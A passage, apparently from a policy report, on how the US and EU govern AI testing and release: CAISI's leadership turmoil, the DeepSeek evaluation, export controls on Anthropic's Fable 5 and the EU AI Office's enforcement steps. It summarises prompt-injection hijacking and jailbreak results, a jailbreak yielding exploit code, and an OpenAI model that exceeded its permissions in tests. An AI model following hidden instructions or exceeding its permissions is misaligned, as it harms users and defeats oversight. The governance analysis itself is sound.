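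Chris Fall replaced him a week after the Post's report. Fall had held senior posts in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and had more recently advised the deputy secretary of commerce. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was leaving after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The department gave no reason.

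Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head. A department official indicated that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the centre has had no permanent director since Burns. Commerce officials said they expected to name a successor within weeks. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's exit, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant.

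Raman is a scientist, and his appointment shortened the chain of command between the testers and the Secretary, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. A governing board could not have prevented the resignations, but its remaining members would have provided some continuity and could have pressed for a proper search.

### Conflict of interest or control of an appointment

There is a reasonable case against putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. He might go easy on old colleagues or know too well how to help their models pass. He might also hold shares whose value depends on the results. Even a scrupulous director would face suspicion whenever Anthropic did well or a competitor did badly.

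Governments normally manage conflicts of this kind without dismissing the official, who can sell the shares and leave decisions about the former employer to a deputy. Under federal standards of conduct, employees generally must stay out of specific matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless an ethics official authorises them to take part. Recusal would have been awkward but possible at a centre with only a handful of leading developers to test. Britain accepted a greater overlap when it made Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, its institute's chief technology officer.

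The reported sequence also does not fit well with an effort to manage a conflict of interest. An ethics check should come before an appointment, when the candidate can agree to conditions. According to the Post, the White House acted after Burns already had the job, when it learned a fact that would have been on his CV. A background in the technology business did not generally rule people out either. Trump had earlier chosen two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, as his AI czar and senior AI adviser.

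The government's relations with Anthropic have also been poor. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the company after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. Burns had already left, so the restrictions cannot explain his removal, but they show that the department overseeing the testing centre was also prepared to act against one of the companies the centre tested.

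On the available evidence, the episode looks more like an effort to control an appointment than to manage a conflict of interest. That judgement could change if the White House published a general rule against appointing recent employees of any frontier developer and applied it to somebody from OpenAI or xAI. The White House did not legally need a rule, because no statute creates the director's post, and so none sets a term or lists grounds for removal.

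The effect on recruitment may outlast the dispute. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked at one of a few companies. If having worked at one of them can end a government career within days, the centre will have fewer candidates, and those who take the job will know how insecure it is.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' summary of the report, carried by CNA, does not name the three officials. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to "co-manage" the centre six months earlier, which would have been in April,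 when Burns left and Fall arrived.

The Associated Press (AP) gave a partly different account on 8 November. Two former officials told AP that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP did not say whether the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

The vacancy, Raman's acting role and Fall's resignation are confirmed, but the evidence for the White House's involvement in running the centre comes from unnamed officials. Two news organisations reported this involvement separately, which makes it more credible, though their sources may overlap.

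A White House official told The Information that the move was made because problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is plausible, because a finding about hacking concerns the intelligence agencies, the Treasury and power grid operators, and a unit two levels below a cabinet secretary may struggle to get their attention. Some observers also told the Associated Press that working nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's letter to Andy Burnham shows what such access can achieve.

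Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving the work to nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks privacy, consumer protection and civil rights suffer as a result.

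The critics are describing a risk, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reports that anyone has changed a finding. But here, as in Britain, access to results does not require control of the centre. The centre could send its results straight to Kratsios and Cairncross and still take instructions only from NIST.

Informal requests from White House aides make the arrangement worse because they may leave no record, and staff who act on them may not know whose authority they are following. When an instruction to NIST is in writing, Congress can ask the Secretary to account for it, and a court or an inspector general can obtain the document. If the White House wants to direct the centre's priorities, a published order naming the responsible official would be more honest and just as fast.

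### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

The centre published its best-known report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, on 30 September 2025, before these changes of leadership. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. The subject was a political choice, because Trump had told the centre in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 to study Chinese models, including how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's views.

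The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately. The main results were:

- Capability: the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.
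- Cost: one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach a similar level of performance.
- Hijacking: the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while doing a job for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them.
- Jailbreaking: when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
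- Propaganda: DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often.

Lutnick said the report showed American AI dominating and DeepSeek far behind, and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion was much broader than the evidence. The centre had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its findings did not cover models made in France or South Korea. Its evaluation of particular American models also could not establish that American AI in general was safe.

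Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the evaluation as political in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) and objected that the evaluation had found no backdoor or malicious code in the models. His objection bears on how dangerous readers should consider DeepSeek, but not on whether the measured rates were right, because a model without a backdoor can still be easy to hijack.

Outsiders can download the DeepSeek models the centre tested and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones. Prices change quickly, and a cost comparison depends on which provider runs the model. The propaganda result is the most subjective of the five, since somebody must first decide which statements are misleading. The hijacking and jailbreaking results are easier to check and more useful to a company choosing a model, and they would have been just as useful without Lutnick's remarks.

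The administration chose to evaluate a foreign rival, and the Secretary supplied the headline. The evaluation was also an easy test of the centre's independence, because the government welcomed the result it published.

### Publication and the new integrity rules

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November the Associated Press overstated the change by saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, issued under the centre's newest name.

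In April the centre had also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which, like GLM-5.3, is a Chinese model. The centre works with the main American developers under voluntary agreements, and some of what it learns from them is confidential for good commercial or security reasons. Even so, if it published on foreign models and said little about domestic ones, Americans would be better informed about foreign models than about the domestic ones they use more.

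The reports stopped before The Information described any move to the White House, so the October plan cannot have caused the change. Kratsios and Cairncross may have been helping to manage the centre by then, and Fall's resignation in July is another possible explanation.

The written protection for government scientists also weakened that summer. On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its integrity policy, which covers all its agencies, including NIST. In the January 2025 version, the department had promised that scientific findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", as quoted in NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The revision dropped those words. NPR's report is about the Census Bureau and does not mention the AI centre, but the policy covers both.

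The new text, the Commerce Department's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still forbids anyone, including political appointees, from falsifying research, which includes leaving out results so that the record becomes inaccurate. The rules would therefore prohibit an official from deleting the worst score from a published evaluation, but they might allow the official to withhold the whole evaluation until after a product launch.

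Enforcement stays inside the department. An integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, decides whether a complaint deserves an investigation. If so, the officer picks five department employees to investigate and then makes the final determination. Complaints against people whom the Secretary or deputy secretary directly supervises go to the inspector general instead. Agencies may keep their own procedures if these do not conflict with the order.

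The full process can take 171 days: 14 for the first review, 120 for the investigation, 30 for the report and seven for the decision. A tester who complains that a superior has suppressed a warning about a new AI model would probably get an answer only after the public had been using the model for months, though the same timetable may be reasonable for a disputed paper on fish stocks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

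On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* lists three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

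Like a board, the Force has several senior members, but they hold their places because Trump chose them. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It is closest to an advisory board of serving officials, though several of them have considerable powers in their own agencies.

The group's first job is to report to Trump within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of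 state, take part from outside.

A group with this membership could settle disputes between agencies that a NIST unit could not, which would answer part of the complaint about coordination. It could also leave the centre with less influence. The June 2026 order on voluntary review of new models had already given the National Security Agency's director the job of designating which models need special treatment for their cyber abilities, in consultation with Commerce through NIST. Clayton has called super intelligence a "national security issue" and argued against a pause in development. If intelligence and defence officials set the agenda, they may pay more attention to the centre's results on hacking than to its results on fraud or discrimination.

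Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. The report to Trump should help answer his question. Trahan's objection will hold whatever the report contains, because the next president can dissolve the group without Congress's approval.

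### Proposals to write the centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. In 2024, before the second Trump administration, committees in both chambers approved bills that would have given a NIST testing body a statutory basis, but neither became law.

If the centre's name and duties were set in law, the president would need Congress's agreement to change them. Trump could rename the centre immediately in his September order on terminology because only his own administration had named it. But federal law already defined artificial intelligence, so the order kept that definition for the time being and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft new language for Congress to consider.

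Making the centre permanent would not by itself make it independent. Under Obernolte's proposal it would still be part of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department. Unless the act provided otherwise, a Secretary could still choose what it tested and when it published. Codifying its present mandate would also make permanent its role as industry's point of contact, which is in tension with its job of examining companies.

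Congress could deal with these problems without creating a commission. An act could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with exceptions for secrets, and to tell the relevant committees whenever anybody outside NIST asked for a change. It could also set qualifications for the director, specify when past employment requires recusal, and give the centre its own budget line. Protecting the director from dismissal during a fixed term would be harder, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can restrict a president's power to remove officials. The publication duty seems the most valuable of these measures, because it would make even a director who can be dismissed at will hard to silence.

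### The six questions

The American centre's legal arrangements are close to those of its British counterpart. In practice, however, the White House has reportedly intervened in the choice of director, and the centre has a weaker record of publishing its findings.

| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The administration. No statute gives the director a term or protection from dismissal, and the White House reportedly forced Burns out. | Developers choose the executives who decide. |
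| Who sets the budget? | Congress funds NIST year by year. About $10 million goes to the centre. | The centre has no budget for release decisions, because it makes none. |
| Who can direct the work? | The Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. According to unnamed officials, Kratsios and Cairncross also help to manage it. | The centre cannot order a developer to wait. |
| Who controls publication? | The Commerce Department. Its integrity policy forbids falsified results but no longer expressly bars political delay. | Developers decide what to disclose about their reasons. |
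| Who decides? | The centre's staff reach the findings, on subjects that the administration can choose. | The developer, unless another part of government uses a power of its own. |
| Who can review? | Congress can ask questions, the department can investigate misconduct, and outsiders can repeat many tests on downloadable models. | The centre has no power to review a developer's choice. |

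## American decisions on access and release in 2026

The testing centre in the Commerce Department has no power to delay a model's release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary used an export law to force one company's newest models off the market. By October, American officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a launch, asked two developers to keep new models from British testers, and drawn up a safety accord with six companies. Congress had not passed a law on releasing AI models, so officials relied on older powers and on requests.

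### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21pm on 12 June the company received a government letter suspending access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that evening that the company was switching off both models for everyone.

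The export restrictions explain the suspension. Anthropic disagreed with the order and thought the flaw behind it was minor, so it had no evident reason of its own to withdraw the models, and it restored them on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. The 18 days usually quoted run from the order, when customers had already used Fable 5 for three days, to when the controls were lifted. The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. A developer that could do so might have kept serving them.

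Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that he invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Commerce has often sent them to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one covering every foreigner in the world.

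It is doubtful whether export law covers remote access to a model. A copy of a model sent abroad plainly leaves the country. When a user in Paris queries a model, however, the model stays on its server, and the Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether the developer has exported anything. Lawfare thought the legal framework at least plausible, because the rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, disagreed, writing on X that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before the question was resolved.

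### A disputed finding

Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If this is right, cutting off Fable 5 only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat most of the comparison,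 and the department published no competing analysis.

Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After the order, researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old safeguards and a new version. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's paraphrase, not a published evaluation. If it is accurate, one part of Lutnick's department had restricted the model over the supposed weakness of safeguards that another part thought highly of.

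Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a step that Lawfare calls "legally dubious". The strongest support for the speculation is Anthropic's comparison, which showed that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done. OpenAI received no such order. But officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more in a stronger model. The June order also came from another department under another law, and Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report. The Pentagon dispute may have made officials quicker to assume the worst, but no public evidence shows that it caused the restrictions.

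### The bargain that ended the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense only if the government was judging the customers more than the model.

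Lutnick withdrew all the controls four days later. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing them and future models, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

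The settlement included a technical fix, but a bargain between the company and the Secretary ended the dispute. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No American statute requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model, but Anthropic's promises about future models bring it closer to needing that approval, and they remain in place after the order that led to them has ended.

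In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress told Commerce that its action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers and raised questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### A voluntary review with a classified test

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that promised a gentler approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The draft would have given the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before their developers shared them with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

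The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
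3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that operators of power grids, banks and similar services can strengthen their defences.

Developers can decline to take part in the scheme. The Commerce Department advises on it through its standards agency, but the NSA director does not have to consult the department when setting the threshold. The department's testing centre also evaluates models under its own voluntary agreements, so a developer could face two sets of government testers.

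The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and has no duty under the order to publish even a summary. Classifying the test helps keep developers from training their models to do well or badly on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. The review covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

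The order gives no one the power to stop a release. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. This does not ban licensing, because another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. Lutnick used one of those powers before the middle of the month. The order also creates no rights that companies can enforce in court.

It soon became hard to tell a voluntary scheme from a compulsory one. In late June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model only to a small group of vetted partners, CNA reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it agreed soon after the government had forced a competitor's model offline. Neither CNA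 nor The Indian Express mentions a test result behind the request.

### British testers at the back of the queue

In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

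This is a respectable reason for a short delay. If a model can find unknown holes in government networks, officials will want to close them before more people gain access to the model. It is a weaker reason for making an ally wait indefinitely, especially one whose testers find weaknesses that American developers then fix.

The claim of a settled policy is also hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. The British institute had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which fits the policy only if American testers had finished first each time. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld in September, was the company's first model that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Mint's account suggests Anthropic was following the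 White House's request, but the company has not confirmed this.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, had lobbied for the reversal. He partly credited a gathering of ministers and AI executives hosted by King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The next day, in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

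Argon was an odd example because it is a Google model, and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. He was confident that the institute would be able to test new models because of "the conversations we've had". He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

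No published test result explains the loss of access or its return. American officials made a political judgement about who should get access first. The companies were free to refuse their request but apparently did not, and British ministers then persuaded the Americans to change their minds. A future request could end the restored access just as easily.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

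Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors on the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, published the full wording in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

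These checks could do some good. An engineer who finds a serious fault could report it to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date, and directors who had received a written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance later. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no auditor and the accord sets no common testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The accord also doesn't require auditors to publish their findings or share them with the government, and it doesn't specify any result that should delay a release.

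The board committee differs from a regulator's board because its members are company directors, who owe their duties to the company and have no public mandate to decide how much risk the country should bear. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company can legally break its promise by ignoring its auditor.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

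A day before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI made the technical finding itself, and that finding led fairly directly to its decision. It acted before the public had the model, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when Lutnick intervened, on evidence that its developer disputed. OpenAI also knew far more about its model than any official could have learned from a short demonstration. The NSA's test of hacking ability might well have missed the fault, which lay in the model's own behaviour rather than its usefulness to a criminal.

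OpenAI's decision does not show that developers can be left to decide alone. The company can reverse it at any time, and it had strong reasons to look careful after its agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. A rival with the same test result and less money might release its model anyway. In his speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but neither government has a rule requiring this.

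### Political judgement, published criteria and appeals

The usual case for ministers is that they have access to secrets, can act quickly and answer to voters. This case is strongest in national security. If a court or an expert panel delayed an urgent order and an attack followed, it would not have to answer to the public. That is a good argument for letting a politician act first. If Amazon's researchers had found that Fable 5 could shut down a power grid, few people would have wanted Lutnick to wait for a hearing.

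The events of June gave less support to the argument from accountability. The public learned of the restrictions from Anthropic, and read Lutnick's letter only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Lutnick himself announced on X that he had approved the model's return. Voters cannot really hold an official to account for a decision whose reasons stay secret. The secrecy was also hard to justify here, because Anthropic publicly described the supposed danger within hours.

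Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if Commerce treated every narrow jailbreak as it had treated this one, companies would essentially stop releasing new frontier models. Just Security suggested that the department could at least publish guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

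Officials can publish criteria without revealing secrets. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On the company's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A developer should not write the standard the government judges it by, but officials could adopt something similar, publish it and keep the test questions classified. With such a standard in place, they would have had to say in June which criteria Fable 5 failed.

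An appeal would be harder to design. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review, judges tend to defer to the executive on security, and an ordinary lawsuit would have taken far longer than 18 days. An emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse after two weeks unless judges with security clearance confirmed it. They would check whether the evidence existed, whether it met the published test and whether officials had treated similar models alike, which in this case would have meant a comparison with GPT-5.5. The judges would not decide how much risk the country should accept.

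The case for elected officials is therefore strongest in the first days of an emergency and then weakens. It also applies poorly to the request about British access, which followed no reported emergency. A published policy on how long American tests could take would have protected government systems while letting Britain know when to expect access.

### The six questions

In 2026 American officials affected the release of frontier models through export law, requests and negotiation. They had no general power to approve or refuse a release.

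| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The president appoints the NSA director, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss him. Under the accord, companies work with outside auditors that the government does not appoint. | The president appoints and can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. Developers choose the executives who decide on most releases. |
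| Who sets the budget? | Congress funds the government's testers. The accord provides no public money for audits. | Export controls come out of the Commerce Department's ordinary budget. |
| Who can direct the work? | The president. The National Cyber Director's office also asked companies to keep models from British testers. | The president can instruct the Secretary. Officials can also press a developer informally, as they did over GPT-5.6. |
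| Who controls publication? | The NSA's test is classified, and officials decide which assessments to share. The accord does not require auditors to publish. | Commerce did not publish its order to Anthropic. OpenAI decides what to disclose about GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| Who decides? | The NSA director sets the threshold for a covered model, but developers choose whether to submit one. | Usually the developer. Lutnick decided on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic extended the cut-off to everyone. |
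| Who can review? | Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. | Courts have a limited role under export law, and the order on voluntary review gives companies no rights to enforce. Congress can ask questions. |

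## The European AI Office: a regulator inside the European Commission

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has a law written for AI under which a public authority can have a model restricted or taken off the market. That law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce it against general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals and spends public money on European AI.

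### The Office, the commissioner and two groups of advisers

The AI Office supervises, but it has no legal existence apart from the Commission. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, an unofficial copy of the Act, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The Office is therefore a departmental unit, like its British and American counterparts, but one that exercises statutory powers.

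The Office is part of the Commission's technology department and works under Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technology. She is the EU's closest equivalent to a minister for AI. Finland's government nominated her and the European Parliament approved the Commission as a whole, so voters cannot remove her directly. She must resign if the Commission's president asks her to, but the Parliament can only dismiss all the commissioners together.

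Formally, she does not decide alone, because the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, decide collectively as a "college" and can vote if they disagree. They leave routine steps to individual commissioners or senior officials, but the full college normally decides on large fines.

The AI Board is an advisory body with one representative from each member state, and it does not govern the Office. Its main job is to help countries apply the Act consistently. The other advisory group is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission lists the panel's tasks as warning the Office about systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting national authorities.

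In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts from the panel's experts during the year before its own powers began. The Commission didn't appoint the experts until ten months into that year, so the panel couldn't send alerts for most of it.

### A hypothetical model, from first warning to final appeal

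Suppose a developer launches a powerful model in Europe, and a researcher then shows a member of the scientific panel that the model can break into a hospital's network despite its safeguards. The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but no authority has to approve a general-purpose model before launch, so customers may well be using the model throughout any official response.

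Under Article 90, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, which covers the most capable ones. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means 31. Because the rule refers to members rather than votes cast, not voting seems to have the same effect as voting no.

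The panel only advises. The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, and then either starts to use its powers or closes the alert, as Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) sets out. Before using its powers, it must inform the AI Board, which has no veto.

The Commission would probably begin by asking the developer for documents. Article 91 allows it to demand the technical records that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work, but the Commission decides whether to do so. Before a request is sent, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

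If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself after consulting the Board, as Article 92 requires. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The panel member who raised the alarm might therefore examine the model, but on the Commission's behalf.

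If the tests confirm the danger, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A request to reduce the risk must rest on an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. For withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. This seems odd, because withdrawal is the harsher step. Neither the Board nor the panel gets a vote on withdrawal.

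The developer can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. Anthropic's settlement with Howard Lutnick in June was a similar bargain, but it was based on a letter, whereas a European settlement would be a formal decision under published rules.

A developer that ignored the request would risk a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. It tells the Board about fines "as appropriate".

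The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, it normally checks whether the Commission acted lawfully and does not substitute its own view of the risk. A request to withdraw a model would probably count as a reviewable decision, since the developer can be fined for refusing it. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the judges can order a suspension.

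The Commission makes every decision that binds the developer, from the alert to the fine. The procedure gives the developer much more protection than Anthropic had in June, including written reasons for a demand for access, a hearing before a fine and a court with full power to change the fine. The procedure does much less to ensure that the Commission acts. Under the articles, the Commission "may" request, evaluate or restrict, and the Office's only deadline is the two weeks for an alert.

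### More independence for the small cases than for the large ones

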